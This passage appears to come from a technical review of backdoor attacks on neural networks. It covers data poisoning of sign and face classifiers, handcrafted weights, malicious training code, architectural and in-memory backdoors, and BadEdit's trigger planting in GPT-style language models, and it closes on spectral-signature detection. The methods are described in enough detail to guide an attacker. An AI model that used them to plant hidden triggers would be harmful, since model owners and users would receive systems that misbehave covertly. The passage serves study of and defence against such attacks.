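In another version, the attacker wanted the network to give any wrong answer. The backdoored network's accuracy on signs with the yellow square dropped to 1.3%. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of such signs correctly, compared with 90.0% without the square. The square therefore makes signs somewhat harder to classify even without a backdoor, so the backdoor's effect has to be measured against the 82.0% figure.

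This time no filters in the first layer had visibly specialised in the trigger. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs, and therefore stickers, appear at many sizes and angles, so the network may build its sticker detector over several layers. The backdoor was visible instead in the three groups of trigger neurons in the last convolutional layer, which the researchers used in their last experiment.

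### The Swedish signs

People often download a network that somebody else has trained instead of training one from scratch. They keep the convolutional layers, which pick out shapes and textures, and replace only the final layers with new ones trained for their own task. This is called transfer learning, and it could plausibly destroy a backdoor, since it discards the layers that produced the false answer and trains the new ones on clean data.

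To test whether a backdoor survives retraining for a new task, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs in five categories. For comparison, they did the same with an American network that had no backdoor. After retraining, the network without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of triggered ones. The backdoored network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones.

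The trigger therefore still worked, but weakly. On signs with the sticker, the second network was 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the clean one. The sticker no longer made the network give an answer the attacker had chosen, and the experiment measured success only by whether the sticker lowered accuracy.

The paper's abstract advertises a larger effect, an average drop of 25%. That figure comes from a further step, in which Gu and colleagues edited the American network by hand before passing it on. They took the three groups of trigger neurons and multiplied the weights leading into them by a factor $k$. In the 2019 version, Gu and colleagues say that they multiplied the neurons' constants, or biases, as well. Each of these neurons outputs the sum of its weighted inputs and its bias if that is positive, and zero otherwise, so the effect is simple:

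$$\max(0,\; k\,w \cdot a + k\,b) = k \cdot \max(0,\; w \cdot a + b)$$

where $a$ stands for the neuron's inputs, $w$ for its weights and $b$ for its bias. A neuron that was silent stays silent, and one that was active becomes $k$ times as active. The results after retraining on Swedish signs were as follows.

| Factor $k$ | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs | Points below the honest network on triggered signs |
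|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no editing) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 25.1 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 35.9 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 39.4 |

Gu and colleagues highlight the drop at $k = 20$, which they say comes with a 3% loss of accuracy on clean images. Their tables show a slightly larger loss of 4.4 points compared with the honestly trained network, and 6.6 points compared with the unedited backdoored one.

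The new layers, trained only on clean Swedish signs, probably react to the American trigger because their weights start out random. Training adjusts a weight roughly in proportion to the signal passing through it, so if the trigger neurons are barely active on clean signs, the weights attached to them hardly change. When a sticker appears, these neurons become active and push the scores of the five categories in arbitrary directions. Multiplying their activity makes the push stronger. This would also explain why the attacker can cause a wrong answer but can't choose which one.

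The table also suggests that the trigger neurons were less specialised than they looked. Gu and colleagues write that these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present. If that were strictly true of Swedish signs, the neurons' activations on clean images would be zero, and multiplying them would not change clean accuracy. But clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons must have responded at least slightly to something in ordinary signs. An average over many images can easily hide such a response.

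This result is awkward for the claim about opacity, because the paper that best represents planting triggers through data gets one of its main results by editing weights. Gu and colleagues understood enough of the network to find the right neurons and correctly predict the effect of strengthening them. But they couldn't have started with weight editing. Training on poisoned data had already produced the sticker detector, and they located it using triggered images, which a defender wouldn't have. Their manual edit only strengthened a rule that the network had learned in training.

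They suggested searching without the trigger, by looking for parts of a network that never become active during validation and examining what those parts do. They still expected detection to be difficult because of the "inherent difficulty of explaining the behavior of a trained network".

The transfer attack depends on someone downloading a backdoored network, so Gu and colleagues examined a popular source of networks, the Caffe Model Zoo, which listed 39 models in 2017. An attacker who could swap one of these models would not need to touch the victim's training data. Users could check a download against a published hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, but 22 of the model pages had no hash. One well-known model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned this. In 2019 Gu and colleagues added that Keras, a widely used software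 library, had a bug that stopped it from checking hashes. When they replaced a listed hash with zeros, Keras still loaded the model.

### An attacker who can only add photographs

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker in a much weaker position. In their example, a camera and a face recognition network have replaced the badge reader in an office building, and the attacker wants the network to mistake them for an employee with access to most of the rooms. The attacker doesn't know what kind of network it is, hasn't seen the training data, and doesn't control the training. They can only add a few labelled photographs to the dataset, perhaps because they belong to the team that collects it.

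Chen and colleagues explain why they study data poisoning. An insider could also change the model's parameters directly, but that requires access to the system, and they point to the "high cost to get access to and manipulate the model". They add that an attack built around one model may not work on another and may not survive retraining, whereas poisoned photographs are still in the dataset when the owner trains a replacement. These arguments concern access and durability, and they would still hold if anyone could read a network's weights.

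The experiments used about 600,000 YouTube video frames showing the faces of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues made the poisoned images from a separate part of the collection so that the attacker would not know the training data. Their main target was DeepID, a nine-layer network they trained from scratch. Without poisoning, it identified 97.83% of test images correctly.

In the simplest attack, the trigger is a single photograph. The attacker makes five copies of it, adds faint random noise to each (at most 5 brightness levels out of 255), labels them all as the target person and adds them to the training data. In ten repetitions with different photographs, the trained network always classified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies of it as the target person. Its accuracy on clean photographs stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%.

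Five images among 600,000 is a strikingly small number, but the rule they plant is narrow. The new copies used to test the network differ from the poisoned images only by noise that a human can barely see, so the network has little more than memorised a picture. The experiment doesn't show that it would respond to a fresh photograph of the same face in different light, as an attacker appearing in person would need it to.

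### Blended patterns and glasses

A more useful trigger works on any face. Chen and colleagues first tried mixing a pattern $k$ into the whole image $x$:

$$\Pi_{\alpha}(k, x) = \alpha \cdot k + (1 - \alpha) \cdot x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how much of the pattern shows. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a face pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 250 becomes $0.2 \times 250 + 0.8 \times 100 = 130$. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise.

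The pattern can be blended in at a low ratio in training, where a faint pattern is less likely to be noticed, and at a higher ratio in use, where a stronger one works better. With 115 poisoned images that contained the noise pattern at a ratio of 0.2, the attack succeeded on 54% of faces when the ratio in use was also 0.2, on 97% at 0.5, and on less than 2% at 0.1. The pattern by itself always produced the target label. So the network had learned something like "the more of this pattern, the more likely it is this person".

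A person cannot blend a pattern into their whole appearance in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues used glasses as the trigger instead. They pasted a picture of glasses onto other people's faces, left the rest of each image unchanged, and labelled the images as the target person. With 57 such images and medium-sized glasses, the attack succeeded on around 90% of faces. The researchers then combined blending with the glasses trigger, making the glasses nearly transparent in the poisoned images and fully visible in use. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 images still gave a success rate above 90%.

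The choice of glasses mattered a great deal. Under the same combined method, 57 images with large black-framed reading glasses gave a success rate of 7.25%, and 115 images with the medium size gave 22%. It took 577 images to get every pair in the study above 90%. Chen and colleagues suspect that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the face. Their abstract's figure of "around 50" poisoned images therefore reflects a good case rather than a typical one.

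When Chen and colleagues tried a different pair of glasses, the network never returned the target label, so it had learned to respond to one design and not to eyewear in general.

### How small a share 57 images is

Against a dataset of about 600,000 images, 57 is roughly 0.01%. That is the natural way to express it, and it makes the attack look almost magical. But all 57 carry the same label, and a dataset of 600,000 images of 1,283 people holds about 468 images per person:

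$$\frac{57}{600{,}000} \approx 0.01\%, \qquad \frac{57}{468 + 57} \approx 11\%$$

About one in nine of the images that teach the network what the target person looks like are pictures of somebody else in sunglasses. (The true share would be a bit higher, since Chen and colleagues held some of the 600,000 images back for testing and for making poison.)

Because some people had far more images than others, each round of training used 90 randomly drawn images per person, or 115,470 in total. For an average target, about 10 of the 90 would be poisoned. DeepID trained on clean data got 99.94% of its training images right, which leaves about 70 mistakes in a round of that size, so 10 poisoned images that the network kept getting wrong would add noticeably to the total. Training lasted 450 rounds, so even in the attack with five copies of one photograph, each copy would have come up around 85 times.

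As with the stickered stop signs, no clean image contradicts the planted rule. The comparison with CIFAR-10 suggests that 11% isn't necessary, at least for a trigger that always looks the same. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 training images each, and the 75 poisoned images in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* are only about 1.5% of one class.

Chen and colleagues tried two simple ways to find the poisoned images in the dataset. Counting the images per person didn't help, because the counts were already very uneven. Discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average of all the images removed none of the poisoned ones, probably because a face with faint glasses is still mostly an ordinary face.

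### Real glasses, and a network with only one poisoned layer

For a physical test, Chen and colleagues had five friends wear a real pair of sunglasses and a real pair of reading glasses, and photographed each person from five angles. In each run they tested on one friend and used the other four friends' photographs as poison, together with digitally made images. With the sunglasses, the attack reached a 100% success rate for two of the friends after 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even after 200. With the reading glasses, the rate was at least 20% for everyone after 80 images. Each person had only five test photographs, so 20% means that one photograph worked, which might be enough for an intruder who can try several angles.

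Chen and colleagues also attacked VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities. They kept the first 37 layers unchanged and trained only the last layer on the poisoned dataset, to test whether a large supply of clean data would defend the network.

The protection was uneven. Five copies of a single photograph still worked every time. The Hello Kitty pattern now needed 1,154 poisoned images to pass 90% success, while the noise pattern reached 99.86% with only 11. Medium purple sunglasses, fully visible in the poisoned images, reached 86.3% with 115 images and 93.1% with 230.

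These results bear on the claim in a way that Chen and colleagues don't discuss. The last layer of VGG-Face only adds up weighted features for each person and turns the totals into probabilities. It is about as simple as the linear classifiers that researchers were poisoning ten years earlier, yet it learned a trigger that worked on nearly any face. To do so, it needed features that already responded to sunglasses or noise, and the unpoisoned layers below supplied them. Those layers are as hard to interpret as any deep network, so the finished system is still opaque, but the trigger can't be explained by depth or opacity in the part that learned it.

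Chen and colleagues attribute the single-photograph attack to the network's capacity. They cite work by Zhang and colleagues showing that large networks can fit their training data very closely. A network that fits five noisy copies of a photograph will probably classify a sixth copy the same way, since all six come from the same distribution.

### What each attacker could have done instead

In both papers, a network learns a trigger from mislabelled images, but the papers' threat models, meaning their assumptions about the attacker's access, knowledge and goals, have little in common.

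| | Gu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the network | The attacker | The victim |
| What the attacker can change | Data, training settings and parameters, but not the layout | A few added images and their labels |
| What the attacker knows | The layout and the training data | Neither the model nor the training data |
| Who could inspect the poisoned data | Only the attacker | The victim |
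| Share of poison in the experiments | 10% to 50% of the digits | About 0.01%, for 57 images |
| Role of the poisoned data | Training turns it into suitable weights | It is all the attacker can reach |

Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a trigger through training data, but their attacker had no other means, so the result doesn't show whether data is the easier route. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' New York paper could use any method that kept the network's layout intact. Gu and colleagues planted the trigger with poisoned data and strengthened it by hand editing, which is some evidence that training was the convenient way to create a new rule in 2017. The evidence would be stronger if they had also tried to write a rule by hand and failed.

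Later researchers often chose to study the weaker attacker. *Demon in the Variant* (2019), a paper on detecting backdoors, contrasts full control of training with the "low bar" of adding 115 images for a success rate of 86.3%. It concentrates on the second threat because it seems both realistic and serious. The figure matches Chen and colleagues' result for sunglasses on VGG-Face. The attack needs few images, but somebody still has to get them into the dataset under a false label, which in the office example takes an insider or an intruder.

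A careful human reviewer would notice the false labels. Blending hides the glasses, but the person in the photograph still doesn't match the label, and a stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong with or without a sticker. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) added a wave pattern to training images and left their labels correct. The trained model then classified several other kinds of sign as a speed limit of 50 when the same pattern was added to them, though the attack worked better on some signs than on others.

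## Planting a trigger without poisoning the dataset, 2018–2026

Since 2018, researchers have planted triggers without poisoning the dataset by retraining finished networks, setting weights by hand, altering training code, changing a network's layout, overwriting parameters in a computer's memory and editing language models. All of these methods need access that the person adding photographs in Chen and colleagues' office example doesn't have. For an attacker with that access, some take less computing and fewer examples than poisoning.

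### Retraining a finished network on synthetic images

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning attack on neural networks*, consider an attacker who has a finished model and can change its parameters, but has never seen the training data. They pick a few neurons in the network and adjust a small patch of the input, step by step, until it makes those neurons strongly active. This patch becomes the trigger, whereas Gu and colleagues chose a sticker first and then trained the network to respond to it. Retraining then only has to connect the chosen neurons to the answer the attacker wants.

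Retraining on triggered images alone would probably damage the model's ordinary performance, so the attacker needs clean images too. Liu and colleagues generate them by searching for inputs that the model assigns to each possible answer. These inputs look completely different from the original training data, but retraining on them, with and without the trigger, works well enough. The attack succeeded on nearly 100% of triggered inputs.

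This attacker doesn't touch anyone's dataset but still plants the rule by training on poisoned examples. The abstract links the attack's stealth to models being "not intuitive for human to understand", so opacity is a problem for the defender here, as it is in Gu and colleagues' paper. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) similarly describes the meanings of weights as "completely implicit", and gives this as the reason users usually don't notice when someone changes them.

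### Setting the weights by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, set out to show that an attacker can plant a trigger without poisoning the data, by writing it directly into the weights instead of training it in. The attacker either trains a network for a customer, as in the New York paper, or takes a published network and later uploads it again. In both cases, the attacker changes some of the parameters but leaves the architecture as it was.

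They begin with the observation that a single neuron can act as a logical connective. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, then

$$\text{NOT } x_1 = \max(0,\; 1 - x_1), \qquad x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The AND neuron outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A person could combine such neurons to write a condition like "this pixel is bright and that one is dark" into an untrained network. A trained network is harder to modify because it already uses its neurons, and a careless change would degrade its ordinary outputs.

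Hong and colleagues look for neurons they can disable without changing the network's accuracy. To find them, they set one neuron's output to zero, measure the accuracy on about 100 images, restore the neuron and move on to the next. From the neurons they find, they choose those that respond most differently to images with and without the trigger.

In a network that has never seen the trigger, this difference is usually small compared with the variation between ordinary images. They enlarge it by strengthening the connections between the chosen neurons in successive layers, and sometimes by weakening the connections from other neurons. They fit one bell curve to a neuron's activity on clean images and another to its activity on triggered ones, and aim for an overlap of less than 1%. If the two curves are equally wide, their averages must be about 5.2 standard deviations apart. Finally, they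 strengthen the connections from the chosen neurons to the target answer. In convolutional layers, they can also overwrite a few filters with the trigger pattern, since a filter responds strongly to a pattern that matches its weights.

In the version published in 2022, Hong and colleagues report results on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and faces (PubFigs). The table shows one trigger for each network, with clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

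| Network and task | Accuracy without a backdoor | Trigger | Poisoned | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 97% | Checkerboard | 97% / 100% | 94% / 100% |
| Fully connected, SVHN | 81% | Checkerboard | 83% / 100% | 81% / 100% |
| Convolutional, SVHN | 89% | Checkerboard | 89% / 96% | 88% / 100% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 92% | Checkerboard | 91% / 98% | 91% / 97% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | Watermark | 94% / 100% | 92% / 100% |
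| InceptionResNet, faces | 98% | Watermark | 98% / 97% | 99% / 99% |

For every trigger they report, handcrafting succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points. They left out combinations in which the trigger didn't suit the network or both methods failed, so the ResNet18 results, for example, cover only the watermark.

Handcrafting took only a few minutes on a laptop for the smaller networks and an hour for the face network, and it used between 50 and 250 sample images. On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues reached a 100% success rate with 50 samples, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 to do about as well. That gap probably depends on the set-up, because the 2019 paper on label-consistent attacks planted a trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier with about 75 poisoned images. Still, these results don't make a strong case that poisoning is easier for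 someone who already has a trained network and permission to change it.

### How far the attackers had to understand the network

Hong and colleagues needed to know the network's layout, every parameter, and how one layer's output feeds the next. They didn't need to know what most of the neurons did, because they could test a neuron by silencing it and checking whether accuracy fell.

The method therefore uses experiments to get around the network's opacity. Its key step is to compare a neuron's activity on clean and triggered images, which is also how Gu and colleagues found the trigger neurons in their sign classifier. The person planting the backdoor can make this comparison because they chose the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't, so the network can remain opaque to them even when the planter can work with it fairly well.

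Trained networks also have spare capacity, which helps an attacker who edits weights much as it helps one who poisons data. Hong and colleagues could alter about 90% of the filters in a convolutional network, one at a time, and lose less than 5% of its accuracy.

The word "handcrafted" fits Hong and colleagues' work on smaller networks better than their work on the larger CIFAR-10 and face networks. For the larger ones, they used what they call a meet-in-the-middle attack. A gradient-based search adjusts the trigger until it causes a large difference at a chosen layer, and the attacker edits only the layers after that. Like Liu and colleagues, they looked for a pattern that the network already responded to instead of writing a detector for a pattern of their choice. The paper clearly shows that an attacker can plant a trigger by editing weights, but it is weaker evidence that a person can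 write any chosen detector into any large network.

### Whether handcrafted backdoors last

Customers often fine-tune a network they receive, training it a little further on their own clean data. To keep fine-tuning from undoing the edits, Hong and colleagues adjust the chosen neurons' biases so that clean images barely activate them. Further training then hardly changes the weights attached to those neurons.

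This worked in their own tests. After five more rounds of training on clean images, the handcrafted backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 with the checkerboard was 88%, compared with 82% for the poisoned network, but with the watermark it was 92%, compared with 96%. A defender can also prune the network by removing filters that clean images rarely activate. Handcrafted backdoors survived pruning better than poisoned ones on house numbers but worse on CIFAR-10, where the success rate with the watermark was 81% after pruning, compared with 98% for the poisoned network.

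An outside test went much worse. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tried handcrafting on VGG-11, an image classifier, as a comparison for an attack of their own. They made 50 backdoored networks with each method and kept the best one:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
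| Poisoned data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Changed architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The handcrafted backdoor did serious damage, but it was the least effective of the three and the easiest to notice from ordinary accuracy. The researchers also took networks trained on German traffic signs and fine-tuned them on Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one round of this training, while the poisoned one faded slowly.

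The two papers tested different kinds of fine-tuning, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on the task the network had already been trained on, while Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched to a new dataset. Neurons that are inactive on German signs may activate on Belgian ones, which would let training change the edited weights. A method with so many adjustable steps may also work best when its inventors apply it. In either case, it is less certain that handcrafted backdoors survive fine-tuning than that they can be built.

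Backdoors made by editing a network's weights directly are difficult to spot in those weights, at least with simple statistics. In the fully connected SVHN network, where the edits changed the largest share of the parameters, Hong and colleagues found that the weights still followed the usual bell curve. They compare a finished network to a compiled program, the form in which most customers receive software, and argue that no automatic tool could find every backdoor in either.

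### Changing the training code

Owners who collect their own data and train their own networks keep out the poisoner and the dishonest supplier, but they rarely write all of their own software. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) consider an attacker who changes the part of the training code that computes the loss. They call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model.

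During training, the altered code takes some of the clean examples, adds the trigger, gives them the attacker's label and computes a second loss on them. It then returns a mixture of the two losses:

$$\ell = \alpha_0\, \ell_{\text{main}} + \alpha_1\, \ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

The sum resembles the one for a poisoned dataset, but the dataset stays clean and the poisoned examples exist only in memory during training.

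A blind attacker can't adjust the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ by trial and error, so the code has to set them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, which determines the direction and size of the update for that loss. It then picks weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible, which keeps the loss with the larger gradient from dominating the other. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor gradient is three times as long as the main one, the main loss gets a weight of 0.9 and the backdoor loss 0.1.

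The method worked on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network trained from scratch with the altered code had the same clean accuracy as one trained with unaltered code, 65.3%, and classified 99% of triggered images as "hen". When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov fine-tuned an existing network instead, changing a single pixel triggered the backdoor 99% of the time, and clean accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%.

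They also backdoored a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was the name of Ed Wood, a director known for bad films. The model classified 98% of reviews that mentioned him as positive, compared with 53% for a model without the backdoor, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. Because real reviewers sometimes mention Wood, the backdoor could activate without the attacker doing anything after training.

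This attacker needs to know the task, the likely network layouts and the general kind of data (a white pixel is a poor trigger in photographs of the Arctic), but not what the weights mean. The evidence stays in the source code, where a careful reader could find it. However, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that three popular code collections tested only the shape of the loss (how many numbers it contained), not its value. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) adds that the altered loss preserves normal training behaviour, so ordinary unit tests would miss it. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) considers this the route with the most potential victims, since many projects can share one piece of code.

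An attacker who controls training may not need examples that contain the trigger. Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe earlier work in which Shumailov and others planted backdoors by supplying unaltered data in a carefully chosen order.

### Building the trigger into the architecture

Gu and colleagues ruled out adding a separate trigger detector because the customer in their scenario had specified the network's architecture. But many users copy an architecture from someone else's project and may not examine it closely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that requires no retraining. Hong and colleagues describe it as inserting a tiny extra network into the target model.

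Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the backdoor entirely in the network's architecture, so that it works whatever the weights are. They add a connection that carries the original image past all the convolutional layers, to a point just before the fully connected ones. A fixed calculation in this connection measures how white and how black each small patch of the image is, then multiplies the two. The product is large only where a patch contains both, as in a small checkerboard. Without a checkerboard, the calculation adds almost nothing and the network trains normally, but when one is present, it adds a number large enough to overwhelm the network's own signals.

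The simpler first version responded to plain white patches, which also occur in ordinary photographs. During training, the network can learn to counteract a component that keeps disturbing it with such false alarms. The checkerboard is rare enough in ordinary photographs to avoid this problem.

The researchers then discarded all the weights in each backdoored network and retrained it on a collection of faces. The backdoors from poisoned data and from handcrafted weights vanished. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to the level of guessing whenever the checkerboard was present, and in the researchers' example the network identified everyone as Will Smith.

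The attacker couldn't have picked Will Smith as the answer in advance. Without knowing the future weights, an attacker can disrupt the answer but can't choose it, because the layout is the same for every possible answer. Anyone who looks at the layout can also see the shortcut, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting any network with such a path from input to output. They also tried using an automated design program to hide a backdoor in a more complicated layout, but the effect was too weak to matter, and further training erased it within a few rounds.

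Building a backdoor into the network's architecture is the only route in which a person writes the whole rule for detecting the trigger and understands every step, so it leaves the most readable evidence. That evidence may become harder to read as architectures grow more complicated. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that automated design can hide such logic inside complex networks. The survey also covers newer attacks in which a backdoored architecture can leak or alter other users' answers when a provider processes several users' requests in one batch.

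### Changing parameters in memory

An attacker can also alter the running copy of a model without changing the data, the code or the stored model. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues propose overwriting a model's parameters in the computer's memory so that it misbehaves on certain inputs. They try to keep the changes few and small to reduce network traffic and the risk of a crash or other visible side effect.

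An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor by changing a few of the bits that store a network's parameters, because some bits affect a parameter's value far more than others. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit turns 0.0317 into a number with 38 digits. An attack that Rakin, He and Fan published in 2020 searches for a small set of parameters whose values the attacker can increase to create a backdoor. Hong and colleagues put the number of parameters at around 600 and note a drawback of the attack, that such large changes stand out from the other weights.

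The attacker needs access to the machine or its memory hardware, and enough knowledge of the model to choose the right parameters. A change made only in memory doesn't alter the file on disk, so the file would still match its published hash, but reloading it would remove the backdoor.

### Editing a language model

Since about 2021, researchers have developed ways to correct single facts in a language model, such as the name of a company's chief executive, without retraining it. *BadEdit* (2024), by Li, Li and colleagues, adapts these methods to plant a backdoor trigger, which anyone could do to a downloaded model before passing it on.

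The editing methods rest on a partial theory of how these models store facts, in which some layers work like a lookup table. An internal signal $k$, the key, represents what the text is about. Multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$ gives another signal, the value, which pushes the model towards an answer. To plant a trigger, the attacker changes $W$ so that the trigger's key $k^*$ gives a value that leads to the target answer, while other keys still give about the same values.

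A simplified version with a single key shows why a rare trigger helps. Let $R$ be the change in value that the attacker wants, and let $c$ measure how much ordinary text uses each direction that a key can take, assuming that it uses them all equally. The editing formula then changes the value for any key $k$ by

$$\Delta W\, k = R \,\frac{k^* \cdot k}{c + \lVert k^* \rVert^2}$$

For the trigger, with $\lVert k^* \rVert^2 = 1$ and $c = 0.01$, the change is 99% of $R$. If ordinary text used those directions a hundred times as much, so that $c = 1$, the trigger would get only half of $R$. A key at right angles to $k^*$ gets none of $R$.

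A trigger's key varies with the surrounding sentence, so one key isn't enough. Li and colleagues use 15 clean examples and their poisoned copies, compute a key and a target value from each, and edit the model in several small batches.

On GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, BadEdit took two minutes and changed about 2% of the parameters. It succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in a sentiment classification task. Fine-tuning the whole model on 67,349 examples, half of them poisoned, took over two hours and also succeeded more than 99% of the time, but the share of exactly right answers in an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5% to 31.6%. After BadEdit, it was 44.3%.

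The backdoor survived fine-tuning on the full clean training set, with success rates of 100% on GPT2-XL and 89% on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards. One of the tests for side effects was also undemanding, because the unedited GPT2-XL answered only 57.8% of the sentiment questions correctly without examples in its prompt, and guessing between the two answers would get about 50% right. With examples it got 86.1% right, and the edited model did equally well.

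BadEdit is an example of interpretability research helping an attacker, but the attacker needed only a rough theory of where to make the edit. Edits to most of the middle layers, from about the 15th to the 35th, worked nearly every time.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge of internals needed | Survival of retraining | Where evidence remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned dataset | Some training examples | None | Returns if the owner trains on the same data again; fine-tuning on clean data may weaken it | Dataset and weights |
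| Retraining on synthetic inputs | Finished model | Layout and parameters | Lost in training from scratch | Weights |
| Handcrafted weights | Finished model and some sample inputs | Layout, parameters and how neurons respond to the trigger | Lost in training from scratch; tests of fine-tuning disagree | Weights |
| Training code | Code that computes the loss | Likely layouts, but not the weights | Returns if the owner uses the same code again | Source code and weights |
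| Architecture | Code that defines the layout | The added component, but not the weights | Survives training from scratch | Layout |
| Memory | Machine that runs the model | Layout and parameters | Lost when someone reloads a clean copy | Memory of the running machine |
| Model editing | Finished model and a few examples | Layout, parameters and roughly where the model stores associations | Survived fine-tuning in tests; lost in training from scratch | Weights |

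The opacity of neural networks makes inserting a trigger by hand more laborious. Hong and colleagues had to test neurons one at a time, decide how far to strengthen each connection and check that the edits would survive pruning. Someone who poisons a dataset adds stickers and false labels and leaves the rest to training. The published comparisons measure computing time and the number of examples needed, both of which can favour editing, but not the expertise that editing takes. If labour and expertise are included, poisoning may still be easier, even for an attacker who could use either method.

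A defender of the claim could also reply that hardly any of these researchers worked out the right weights by inspecting the network. Only the architectural detector needed neither gradients nor examples. Liu and colleagues retrained the network. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's code generates poisoned examples, and BadEdit starts from 15 of them and uses an optimiser to find the target values. Even Hong and colleagues watched how neurons responded to triggered images, and used gradients for their larger networks.

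This reply is right about how attackers find the weights. People still can't reliably change a large network without running it on examples, because the network is opaque. But that claim is much weaker than the original one, since the examples don't have to enter anyone's training data. Hong and colleagues' method for smaller networks uses them only for measurement, much as a programmer runs a program to see what a change has done.

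The routes differ more in the access they require. A stranger who posts pictures on the web may be able to poison a dataset that somebody later collects there, but can't edit weights on a company's computers. Data isn't always the easier target, however. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of an owner whose training images all come from secure cameras. Outsiders can't easily poison those images, but they may have written much of the code that trains on them.

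## Searching datasets and image classifiers for triggers, 2018–2023

From 2018, researchers built tools that look for backdoors without working out what a network's weights mean. Defenders who have the training data can compare how the trained network responds to images with the same label. Those who have only the finished network can remove neurons that ordinary images don't activate, or search for a small change to an image that makes the network give a particular answer. None of these methods requires knowing the trigger, but each relies on an assumption about how triggers behave.

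### Spectral signatures

Suppose a carmaker trains a network on a dataset in which some of the images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with stickers. Before the network gives an answer, its later layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that training strengthens the part of the representation that responds to the sticker, because the sticker alone is enough to predict the label. The representations of the poisoned images should then lie some distance from those of clean images with the same label.

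The carmaker doesn't know in which direction the stickered signs lie, so Tran and colleagues look along the direction in which the representations vary most. To see why this works, suppose that 100 images are labelled "speed limit", of which 90 are real and 10 are stickered stop signs, and that each representation has only two numbers. The real signs average (0, 0) and the stickered ones average (6, 8), 10 units away. Within each group, the two numbers vary independently with a variance of 1.

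A covariance matrix records how much each number varies and how far the two vary together. For this mixture it is

$$\Sigma = \Sigma_{\text{within}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + 0.09\begin{pmatrix}36 & 48\\ 48 & 64\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.24 & 4.32\\ 4.32 & 6.76\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, here 0.1, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages. The variance is 10 along the line that joins the two groups, and only 1 at right angles to it. The defender can therefore find this line from the matrix alone, without knowing which images are poisoned. The line's direction is the top eigenvector of the matrix. It is also the top singular vector of the table of representations, once the defender has subtracted the average from every row.

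An image's score is its squared distance from the overall average, measured along this line. The average is 1 unit from the centre of the real signs and 9 units from the centre of the stickered ones, so an image at the centre of the real group scores 1 and one at the centre of the stickered group scores 81.

In the full method, the defender trains a network on the suspect data, scores the images under each label separately, discards the highest-scoring images and retrains from scratch. The defender has to guess the largest number of images an attacker could have added, and discards 1.5 times that many. In the example, the defender discards 15 images, at least five of which are real signs.

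Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups, apart from a small share of each, if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

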